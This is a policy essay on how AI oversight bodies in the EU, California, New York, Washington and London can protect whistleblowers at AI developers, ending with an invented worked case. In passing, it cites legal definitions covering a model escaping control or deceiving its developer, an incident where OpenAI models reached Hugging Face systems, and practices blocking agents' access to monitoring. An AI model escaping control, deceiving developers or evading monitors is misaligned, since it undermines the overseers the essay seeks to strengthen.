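When a case can't succeed without the source, the regulator has to decide which outcome matters most. It may be able to order the company to run the weapons test now by proving only that nobody has run it. Punishing the manager who cancelled the test requires much more proof. If the source won't testify, the regulator can settle for the order, bring a smaller case based on the documents, or drop the charge against the manager. Dropping a good charge is a loss to the public, especially if the manager goes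 on to do the same thing elsewhere. But if an agency promises a source secrecy and then calls her as a witness against her will, it shouldn't expect another insider from that company to come forward.

### The published decision and the award

Many people who never see the file will read the decision. Under the NRC's directive, letters telling a company the results of an investigation are normally public and shouldn't contain anything that could reveal the source. The agency's earlier letters asking the company for information stay off the public record.

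The wording of a decision can increase suspicion of the source. In the example with nine people at the meeting, each of the two objectors carried 37 percent of the suspicion. If a decision said "an employee who objected at the meeting told investigators" and readers took that employee for the source, each objector's share would rise to 50 percent. "Witnesses and company records show" would leave it at 37 percent. A decision should also never mention that an inquiry began with a complaint, even when the source has agreed, because readers would then draw conclusions from the decisions that don't mention one.

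Whistleblower awards also create public records. The SEC's notices inviting award claims don't reveal whether an insider helped, because the agency posts one for every case with large enough penalties. When it announces an award, it provides no information about the recipient, according to The National Law Review.

When a regulator oversees few companies and imposes few penalties, the size of a whistleblower award can identify the case. SEC awards are 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, so a $5 million award means the government collected between about $17 million and $50 million. Dozens of financial cases may fit that range, but if an AI regulator had imposed only one penalty of that size, anyone could work out which company's employee had received the award. The regulator could instead publish yearly totals, and wait until there were several awards before publishing any.

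Secrecy can also protect the agency from criticism. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) describes growing concern that the SEC has used whistleblower anonymity as a "carte blanche" to withhold all sorts of information about its award programme. An outsider can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a source or hides a foolish decision. If the agency published how many reports it received, how long it took to handle them and how many led to action, people could judge the programme without identifying anyone, as long as the figures weren't broken down by company.

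A source who challenges an agency's award decision in court may have to ask for anonymity again. When a man with numerous tax whistleblower claims asked the U.S. Tax Court to keep his name out of the record, the tax authorities objected that his reasons weren't specific enough to outweigh the public's interest in knowing it. The court also asked him to explain why his heavy use of the court wasn't itself a matter of public interest. An agency should warn sources about this before they appeal.

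### What an agency owes a source it has exposed

The agency's first duty is to tell the source, on the day it finds out, what the company has seen, when the company saw it and what the company is likely to infer. Telling her is embarrassing, and officials will be tempted to wait until they are sure someone has recognised her. The Commission's officials waited in 1974 because they thought a threat was a bluff.

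Legal deadlines are another reason for speed. A nuclear worker has only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint, so one who learns after seven months that a letter exposed her may already have lost her claim. Under the U.S. Code, SEC whistleblowers can sue an employer within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of learning the important facts, but no later than ten years after the retaliation. If they win, they get their jobs back, double their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs.

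The agency should give the source a written account of what it did, so that the source doesn't have to sue to find out. The Commission argued that Adams had missed the five-year deadline for suing. The European Court of Justice rejected this because he couldn't have known about the Swiss lawyer's visit until the Commission described it in its defence.

She will also need practical help. The Whistleblower Directive requires member states to give sources access to free, independent advice and effective help from the authorities in dealing with anyone who might retaliate. Where national law provides for it, an authority can certify that she qualifies for protection, so she doesn't have to prove this to a court or a new employer. If she agrees, the agency can also tell the company's board in writing that it knows who she is, will watch how the company treats her, and expects to be told of any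 attempt to investigate her. Unless she agrees, officials should keep refusing to confirm her identity, even if the whole company seems to know it.

Compensation is the hardest duty to enforce. The Commission repaid Adams's bail and his legal fees in the criminal case. In March 1980 a committee of the European Parliament asked the Commission to make him an extraordinary payment for the psychological and physical consequences of what he had done (Donnez, 1980, in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee*). Two months later the Commission paid him £25,000 without admitting liability, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard. In June 1986, more than eleven years after his arrest and seven months after he won his case, another minister said the Commission was still studying the details of his claim (Hansard).

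American sources may get less. The Privacy Act lets people sue a federal agency that wilfully mishandles records about them, but in 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court held that they can't recover damages for mental distress under it. An engineer whose name leaked through carelessness might have no claim against the agency. An AI oversight body could set aside money for legal fees and lost wages, and let someone outside the investigation decide on payments within weeks. It should pay without requiring proof that the leak was deliberate, because the source will need money for a lawyer and rent long before anyone establishes who was at fault.

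## What AI oversight bodies can do today

In December 2026 an insider with a concern about an AI company can take it to officials in Brussels, Sacramento, New York, Washington or London. What those officials can do with it, and how safely, depends largely on five questions:

1. Can the insider report without giving a name?
2. Does the law protect the insider's identity?
3. Must the body look at the report?
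4. Can it compel the company to answer?
5. Does it question companies routinely, so that a report-led inquiry wouldn't stand out?

Most of these bodies are new to AI, and New York's law hasn't taken effect, so this section relies mainly on the rules and only occasionally on practice.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office launched its reporting tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An outside evaluator under contract to a developer would probably qualify too. Users can report in any official EU language through the Office's anonymous two-way inbox.

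The Office has promised to confirm within seven working days that it has received a report, and to say within fourteen working days whether the matter falls within its powers. It should then explain what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These promises only cover replies, so the Office can still decide that a report doesn't justify an inquiry. Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, which is too long for an insider whose company will release a model in a few days. The Office can read a report faster than that, but an insider can't count on it.

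The Commission also runs a complaint tool for the general public, which insiders could easily open by mistake. Its form requires a name and contact details. According to the European Commission, the tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models. An engineer who used it to report a skipped weapons test would therefore reveal her name in a complaint the tool doesn't cover. An academic who heard about the test from a friend couldn't use either tool.

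Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has automatically covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. Pingen describes confidentiality as the main safeguard in the months before then. The European Commission also has a separate duty to keep a source's identity secret, which the European Court of Justice enforced in the Adams case. The Commission says that the AI Office has documented internal procedures for protecting identities, but the Adams case is a reason to ask whether they cover what officials show to the company concerned.

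Some gaps remain. The Directive works through national laws, so what a source can claim from her employer depends on the country. Someone who reported in March 2026 and lost her job in October may have to argue about which rules apply. The biggest gap is in the United States, where most of the leading developers employ most of their technical staff. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract would struggle to use French or German employment law against her employer. Her main protection is the inbox's anonymity, as it was for everyone before August.

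Of the bodies described here, the Office has the strongest powers over companies. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a company must keep about its model and any other information needed to check whether the company is complying. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the company's documents are not enough to establish whether it is complying or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. For these evaluations, it can require access through the model's ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

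The power to evaluate a model is particularly useful for protecting sources. Suppose the Office hears that a developer skipped the weapons test. If it wrote to ask why, the company would look for whoever talked. The Office could instead have its own experts test whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Their questions would be about the model, so they wouldn't need to mention a meeting, a checklist or a date. The company might still wonder why the Office picked this model, but a new and very capable model is an obvious choice.

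This works less well before a release, when it would do the most good, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company has put on the EU market. An evaluation also takes skilled staff and time.

The AI Act doesn't set a schedule for inspections, but developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have agreed to send the AI Office a report on the risks of their most capable models around the time of release. The Office could follow up every report with the same list of questions, including one about which planned tests the developer did not complete. It could then ask about an insider's concern in a letter that every developer expects. The Commission has the power to do this now, and doing so would cost far less than a programme of visits.

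### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is much clearer about what insiders may report than about how officials should protect their names. The law, which came into force in January 2026, gives special protection to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can warn the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, even if the company has broken no law.

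The employee, however, needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

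*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough for protection. An engineer is unlikely to estimate the death toll that precisely before deciding whether to call someone. Sayidali and colleagues also think the threshold is too high, and prefer the wording in the Senate bill, which doesn't require a catastrophe.

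Other employees can use an older California law, which protects anyone who reports a violation of the law to the government. LawAI notes that this includes violations of SB 53 itself, so the older law may be the more useful protection. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer commits in its framework to test for weapons risks before every release, skipping the test breaks the law. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this happened can report it without having to claim that it could cause fifty deaths.

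A published promise also gives officials an ordinary reason to ask about the test. Under SB 53, an official can quote the company's framework and ask for proof that it followed each part. But a vague promise, such as one to "assess biological risks as appropriate," would be much harder to break and harder to ask about.

Of the six people who knew about the skipped weapons test, the two engineers are almost certainly covered employees. Their manager probably is too, and the company lawyer might be. The outside evaluator has no protection, because neither SB 53 nor the older law extends to contractors or companies that evaluate models. LawAI says that a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to rely on that before a court has ruled.

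#### The internal channel

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report concerns to the company anonymously. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

These rules make it harder for a middle manager to bury a report. They also mean that senior executives may read the source's own words and could compare them with her emails. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify who made many of these reports, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. At a company with 3,000 employees and a safety staff of 40, restricting the channel to the safety staff would by itself cut the possible sources to 40. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from looking for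 the source.

An employee can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. An honest employee whose concern has little basis could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

#### What the attorney general must keep secret

SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, but LawAI criticises the law for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality in any of its channels to government. The older statute that set up the hotline requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but doesn't address confidentiality after that.

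SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so a company's lawyer can't use one to get them. But the attorney general may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, he must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. The source's safety isn't on that list. The attorney general could fill this gap with a one-page policy telling staff to remove identifying details before they share a report, and to ask the source first if they can reach her.

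From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also produce a yearly "anonymized and aggregated" summary of covered employees' reports. Reports are hard to anonymize when they come from so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that met the law's definition of a frontier developer, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as a large one. Others have probably crossed the thresholds since, but the number is still small.

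Suppose there are five companies, and each can be the subject of at most one report a year. Four each have a 10 percent chance of being reported. Managers at the fifth know that they dropped a weapons test despite two colleagues' objections, so they put their company's chance at 50 percent. If the summary shows that the attorney general reviewed only one report across the whole industry, the managers' estimate rises to 69 percent. If it also shows that the report concerned testing before a release, they will be almost sure that it was about their company. If the summary shows no reports, they will learn that nobody has gone to the attorney general yet.

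The law requires the attorney general to omit anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, so he could write "fewer than ten reports" and leave out their subjects. In this example, the managers' estimate would then stay at 50 percent. The legislature would learn very little from such a summary, but it could still learn how long the office takes to review a report and how many staff it has to review them.

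#### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California has shown that it can compel answers. In August 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. His office served an investigative subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued it in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) gives the central allegation, that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

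No insider's report is publicly known to have contributed to the subpoena or the suit. The Hugging Face incident was already public, so the attorney general didn't need a tip to start asking questions. But a well-run office would not reveal an insider's help, so we can conclude very little from its silence.

Press reports about insiders' concerns can help protect later sources. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. An official who wants to ask about ignored warnings can now point to that report, and anyone who read it could have prompted the question.

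The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's main duties, such as failing to follow a safety framework, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue brings in that much in less than eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the source is a bigger threat to the company than that fine. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would make other employees afraid to speak up.

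#### Routine contact in the wrong office

SB 53 creates some routine contact between companies and the state. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, by default every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office. The office must review those reports, but it only "may" review reports from the public.

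Covered employees' reports about catastrophic risk go to the attorney general, while these routine documents go to the Office of Emergency Services. The documents give the Office of Emergency Services a regular reason to write to developers, but LawAI says it lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, so it can't do much about a poor answer. The attorney general can subpoena developers but has no regular reason to write to them. The two offices could agree on a standard set of questions to send developers after each quarterly summary. Since the provision on passing reports to other agencies doesn't mention these summaries, the offices' lawyers would need to decide how much they can share.

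Two laws that California's governor signed in September 2026 may eventually make it easier to protect sources. The laws set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. If outside audits become routine, an auditor could examine the test an insider raised concerns about along with many others. Developers would still choose much of what auditors see, and auditors who find something alarming will need their own protection.

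Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. LawAI is more positive, saying the law greatly improves on what came before but only partly succeeds in protecting whistleblowers. "Illusion" seems too harsh for a law that lets any employee report a company's broken safety promise. The word is a fairer description of the law's confidentiality, which depends mostly on the attorney general's good practice.

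### New York

In September 2026, before New York's AI law took effect, Attorney General Letitia James invited AI workers and anyone else with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal practices to use her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that her alert didn't name a company or an investigation. That was sensible, because naming a company would have led its managers to look for a source.

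New York's attorney general can already use the state's data-security law and the office's broader powers over fraud, hacking and privacy. From 1 January 2027, the office can also enforce the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Like SB 53, the act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

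On 17 November, New York Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she had chosen Cristy Phillips to lead it and was still hiring other staff. Because the unit will also help investigators elsewhere in the office, it is important to limit who can read the original reports from the start, before staff get used to sharing them.

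A second body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the state's Department of Financial Services, will receive incident reports. Frontier developers must tell DIGIT about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. DIGIT must review developers' reports. Anyone else can also report an incident, but DIGIT doesn't have to review those reports.

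The RAISE Act treats an insider like any other member of the public. It doesn't mention employees' reports or require DIGIT to accept anonymous ones, although its list of what a report must contain doesn't include the reporter's name. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. DIGIT officials could legally leave a report unread, even a detailed and accurate one from an engineer who knows about a frightening incident.

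A report about a skipped weapons test might not fit DIGIT's form. The Act defines a critical safety incident as certain thefts of or unauthorised changes to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A skipped test is none of these, because nothing has happened yet. The attorney general's portal is the better place for the report, particularly if the company promised the test in its framework.

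One practical argument for the "may" is that a public form can attract thousands of useless reports, and a small office that had to review all of them might miss the important one. DIGIT could still commit to reading any report that describes an incident from inside a named developer and contains at least one claim that a document could disprove. A few officials could do this, since the law covers so few companies.

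The RAISE Act does not address retaliation, but this matters less because New York already has a broad whistleblower law. LawAI says this law protects contractors as well as employees, and covers significant dangers to public health or safety even when they threaten only one person. In this respect it is better than SB 53. However, an engineer in California who writes to New York's portal may not be able to use New York's employment law against her employer.

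#### How New York could create routine inquiries

If James's appeal for reports leads companies to think their staff are more likely to talk, those companies will be quicker to assume that an inquiry began with a report. Suppose a company used to put the chance of a report in any quarter at 10 percent, and the appeal raises its estimate to 20 percent. If the regulator opens an inquiry after every report and in 20 percent of the quarters without one, the company's estimate of the chance that a given inquiry began with a report rises from 36 to 56 percent. A regulator that advertises for sources should therefore increase its routine inquiries at the same time.

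New York is unusually well placed to do this. Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT, whose registration portal opened on 10 November. Each must name three contacts for questions from DIGIT and other government bodies, renew its registration every two years and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. As in California, developers must also send summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. DIGIT can adopt rules that add reporting requirements.

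DIGIT could use that last power to make every developer submit its launch checklist within a month of each release. An insider's report about one checklist would then lead officials to a document they already had. The law lets DIGIT use the companies' fees to pay for the staff needed to read every checklist, which removes one of the usual objections to routine inquiries. DIGIT may also pass incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, so New York has a clearer way than California to use routinely collected information in enforcement. It is too early to know whether the state will do so.

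Insiders may soon be able to take their concerns to attorneys general in several more states, each with different rules on secrecy. Florida has tried to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and Democrats who promised tougher technology policy did well in November's state elections.

### Washington

No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers in AI companies, though members of Congress have proposed several. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of these proposals. It would protect reports made inside a company as well as to the government, and prevent employers from forcing disputes into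 private arbitration. The amendment would also cover contractors.

Neither proposal had become law by early December. Grassley's bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes first. The amendment's best remaining chance is the defence bill. Even the strongest version would mainly help people after their employer had punished them. An agency receiving their reports would still need its own rules for keeping their names secret.

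The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft from June 2026 with its own whistleblower protections. It would also block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, its main Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from it (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

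Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one national set of rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's aim as avoiding a patchwork of state laws. A single federal inbox would be easier for a frightened engineer to find than five state ones, but Congress could remove SB 53's protections before a federal replacement works. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so its protections depend heavily on the exact wording of the federal law.

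Anthropic's own draft bill led to the same argument in October. It would have required registered outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about imminent risks within 72 hours, but it would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic then said it would change the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

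The evaluators' duty to report is worth keeping in any later bill. If officials regularly receive reports from evaluators, a company can't be as sure that an employee prompted an official's question. The evaluators' contacts inside the company would also be less exposed, because everyone would know that the evaluators were required to report.

Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that at the end of September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election. Republican senators also blocked attempts to speed up two other safety bills.

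#### Congress as a place to report

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections, effective January 2027, and have promised to investigate AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes a post by Senator Ed Markey joking that they would need to "plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas. Congressional committees can compel documents and testimony. Party leaders haven't decided whether to create a new committee for AI, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own powers.

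Taking a secret to a senator's office is risky because politicians want public hearings, staff change jobs, and several committees may want the same witness. An insider in California may also lack legal protection. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. She should ask a lawyer about this before sending anything to a committee.

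#### The FTC and the SEC

The Federal Trade Commission can already demand documents and testimony from AI companies. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents and their safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As in California, no insider's report is publicly known to have prompted these demands.

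The October subpoenas were broad and went to two companies, which helps protect sources. If an insider at either company had told the FTC about an ignored warning, the relevant email would be one of thousands of documents. The demands for testimony need more care, because a lawyer's questions to one executive can reveal which email the agency cares about.

The FTC accepts complaints from the public, and its standard form doesn't require a name. When someone requests its records, it can also use the exemption for confidential sources. But it has no dedicated channel for AI insiders and doesn't have to investigate any particular complaint. Its authority covers unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised a weapons test it never ran may have deceived its customers, but it would be harder to bring a case against one that never mentioned the test.

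Some insiders may do better to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the registration documents for its planned share offering, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If an AI company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and an employee knows that it doesn't, she may have evidence of securities fraud. She could report it through a lawyer without giving the SEC her name, and the SEC's whistleblower programme would offer her firm statutory secrecy and a possible award.

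The SEC route is open only when the concern involves misleading investors about something important to them. A dangerous decision that the company has honestly disclosed wouldn't qualify. The SEC also has no experts whose job is to judge biological risks. But until Congress creates a channel for AI, the SEC offers anonymous sources the best protection available in Washington.

#### Bodies that can only ask

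The federal centre for testing AI models, CAISSI, can advise companies but can't make them answer. On 16 October it joined the National Security Agency's AI security centre and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. These include limiting AI agents' access to tools and networks, and blocking their access to monitoring systems.

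CAISSI probably counts as a federal authority under SB 53. A covered employee in California could therefore take a concern there and keep the state's protection against retaliation, even though CAISSI couldn't demand any documents. Its technical staff might understand the problem better than anyone at the FTC, but they would need the employee's permission to tell a more powerful agency about it.

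The White House has chosen voluntary measures for companies as well. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Supporters can reasonably say this is faster than waiting for Congress. But the accord doesn't give insiders a government office to write to, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise hasn't necessarily broken a law.

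In September the president promised that his administration would not hinder the AI industry's growth, and in October he made the FTC's chairman one of the vice chairs of a new White House task force on AI. This doesn't show that the FTC would mishandle an insider's report, but the insider may want to know whether people outside the investigation could see it.

### London

Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, has its headquarters in London, so British law matters for its staff. The UK AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation and has no legal power to demand documents. An insider can write to it, but it has no duty to investigate what she sends.

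Unlike most of the stronger regulators, the institute regularly questions companies about their models. If its staff ask about a biological weapons test, the company has little reason to think that somebody complained. This cover depends on the company's cooperation, however, and the institute may hesitate to press an inconvenient question for fear of losing access to the next model.

Britain's main whistleblower law is the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. It protects workers, including many contractors and agency staff, who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger. They don't have to show that anyone has broken a law or that fifty people might die, so in this respect the Act suits AI better than SB 53. A worker who loses her job can ask an employment tribunal for uncapped compensation.

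The Act gives the simplest protection to people who report to their employer or to a body on an official list, and each listed body covers only certain subjects. The AI Security Institute wasn't on the list when the government founded it in 2023, and does not appear to have been added since. People who report to an unlisted body have to meet extra conditions, such as showing that they reasonably feared punishment or the destruction of evidence if they told their employer. Adding the institute to the list would be a small change, and would spare engineers from having to study those conditions before reporting to it.

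Several listed regulators can compel answers within their own fields. The data protection regulator can demand information about how a company uses personal data. Its staff commit a crime if they knowingly disclose confidential information about an identifiable person without lawful authority. The FCA can question a bank about an AI system it uses to approve loans. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online services covered by the country's online safety law.

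No regulator listed under the 1998 Act is charged with overseeing whether developers test if their models could help make biological weapons. An insider who knows that such a test was skipped might connect the concern to one regulator's subject, but an official whose job is data protection will have little reason to spend a month on biological weapons. The Act also doesn't require a listed regulator to investigate a disclosure, though each must publish a yearly account of those it receives. Defenders of the British approach say that existing regulators know their industries and can deal with AI where people use it, which is a good argument for AI in lending but a poor one for dangers that arise inside a developer before anyone uses the model.

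### The five answers compared

The table describes the situation in early December 2026, except for the entries on DIGIT and New York's routine reporting, which describe the rules that start on 1 January 2027. "Routine cover" means regular contact with developers that could hide an inquiry prompted by an insider's report.

| Body | Anonymous report? | Identity protected by law? | Must it look? | Can it compel answers? | Routine cover? |
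|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, with a two-way inbox | Yes, though remedies vary by country | Promises a reply, not an inquiry | Yes, and it can test models | Possible through reports on new models |
| California attorney general | No guarantee in SB 53 | Partly: public-records exemption and early hotline secrecy | No clear duty | Yes | Little; routine summaries go to another office |
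| New York attorney general | Yes, through a portal | Partly; the RAISE Act adds no rule for insiders | No clear duty | Yes | Possible through DIGIT |
| New York's DIGIT | The law doesn't say | Incident reports exempt from public-records requests | Only developers' reports | Can require registration and reports | Yes, regular risk summaries |
| FTC | Yes, through a general form | Partly, through a records exemption | No | Yes | Little, apart from broad investigations |
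| SEC, for securities violations | Yes, through a lawyer | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes | Some, through company filings |
| CAISSI | No special channel | No special rule | No | No | Some, through voluntary tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | No special channel | No special rule | No | No | Yes, while companies cooperate |
| Listed UK regulators | Often | Depends on the regulator | No | Yes, within their own subjects | Varies, and rarely about frontier models |

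## A worked case for an AI oversight body

This case is invented, including the company, the regulator and the dates. Fennmark, an AI developer, promises in its published safety framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons after the model's last round of training. On 20 April 2027 it tests a new model, F4, which passes. It then trains F4 for two more weeks to improve its coding, and releases it on 11 May without repeating the test. The published report on F4 gives the April result but leaves out the extra training.

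Nine people know this: five testers, three training engineers and the head of the launch. Five of the nine discussed it in a chat on 4 May, where two of them objected and one called the April result "a stale pass". On Monday 7 June, a tester who had said nothing in that chat writes to the Office, a regulator that supervises six large developers, through its anonymous two-way inbox.

Fennmark's managers know they broke a promise, so even before anyone contacts them, they put the chance that someone reported it at 30 percent. If someone did, it was one of the nine. The Office can't lengthen that list of suspects, but it can avoid helping Fennmark shorten it and avoid confirming that a source exists.

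### The careful run

An intake officer reads the report the same day and sends four questions through the inbox the next morning, asking how many people know, where else someone could see the problem, whether anyone has objected in writing, and which words or facts in the report would point to only a few people. The source replies on Wednesday. She describes the chat and explains that every test record carries the number of the version tested, and that about 60 people in the testing and training departments can open those records. The officer considers asking her for a copy of one but decides against it, because Fennmark logs who opens each file and the Office can get the record from the company. Fennmark still doesn't know about the report, and the Office can now look for the version number without her help.

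The Office then has to decide how fast to move, because F4 is already on sale. The Office's technical staff test every new model through ordinary customer accounts within a few weeks of release, so F4 is due for testing in June anyway. They find that F4 gives no more help with biological weapons than older models do. This result doesn't replace the missing test, since the safeguards on the public version may hide what the model can do, but it makes an immediate call to Fennmark harder to justify. If F4 had given dangerous help, the Office would have called that day and cited its own test as the reason.

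Next the officer writes a summary for the investigators. She leaves out the chat, its date, the phrase "a stale pass", the number nine and the source's department. She also chooses to leave out the company's name, so the investigators learn only that a developer may have released a model this year without repeating a promised test on the final version. To them, the source could be anyone at six companies, and they can't treat Fennmark differently by accident. But they may overlook the problem when the records arrive, in which case the officer will ask for a second reader for all six sets of answers.

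Every quarter the Office asks all six developers for the complete test records of every model released so far that year. The next request is due on 1 July, so the investigators change nothing and wait three weeks. A letter to Fennmark alone would have been quicker, but the managers would have learned from it that somebody had talked. Because the quarterly request would have come anyway, their estimate of the chance that somebody talked stays at 30 percent. If the Office sent such requests in only one quarter in five when nobody had reported, this one would have raised the estimate to 68 percent.

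The developers send records for 14 models. A technical official lists the tested version of each model beside the released version. Twelve pairs match, but Fennmark's doesn't, and neither does one from another developer. The Office no longer needs to rely on the source, since anyone who read the records could have found the mismatch. It asks both companies to explain, and questions a third company chosen by lot. The other developer's mismatch turns out to be a typing error, but if the Office had ignored it, Fennmark might have wondered how officials knew which mismatch mattered.

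Fennmark replies that the extra training was too minor to count. The Office wants to know who decided that. Officials interview all 60 people in the two departments, for half an hour each and with the same questions, because the records name only four of the nine people and asking to see exactly those nine would show Fennmark that somebody had supplied a list. They then interview the managers who approved the launch. With two officials at each, the departmental interviews take 60 hours of the Office's staff time. Several people, including the source, describe the decision. Nobody asks who contacted the Office, and the group of possible sources is still nine.

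The Office publishes its finding on 29 October, after Fennmark and the head of the launch have seen the evidence and responded to it. The finding cites three company records: the framework, the test record of 20 April, and the release record for a version finished on 3 May. It doesn't mention "concerns among staff", which would have made it more damning but would also have sent the managers back to the chat to look for the source. The Office fines Fennmark and orders it to run the test, which F4 passes.

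The officer tells the source the result through the inbox, asks whether anyone has treated her or her colleagues differently, and asks again after three months and after a year. If managers think objectors are ten times as likely to report as other people, they now see an 11 percent chance that each objector is the source and a 1 percent chance that she is, the same as before the Office did anything. The two objectors, neither of whom reported, are still under more suspicion than anyone else.

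The careful run took almost five months. If the Office had only wanted someone to test F4, one phone call might have got that done in a week.

### The same report with a careless first letter

Suppose instead that the Office has no intake officer and no quarterly request. On Wednesday 9 June the official who opened the report writes only to Fennmark. He asks why it didn't repeat the biological test on F4, mentions that staff objected on 4 May, and requests the file "F4 bio summary, April". He thinks precise questions will be harder to dodge.

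| Fact in the letter | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| Fennmark didn't repeat the test | 9 |
| Staff objected on 4 May | 5, the members of the chat |
| The title of the file | 2 of those five, according to the access log |

One of the last two is the head of the launch, who approved the release. The other is the source.

Before the log is checked, Fennmark's managers remember the chat, estimate a 43 percent chance that each objector is the source, and suspend one of them that afternoon. On Friday the security team finishes checking the log, and the managers turn their attention to the real source. They can identify her because they know the file's title. Without the title she would have stayed hidden, but two innocent colleagues would have remained under suspicion, which is also a poor outcome.

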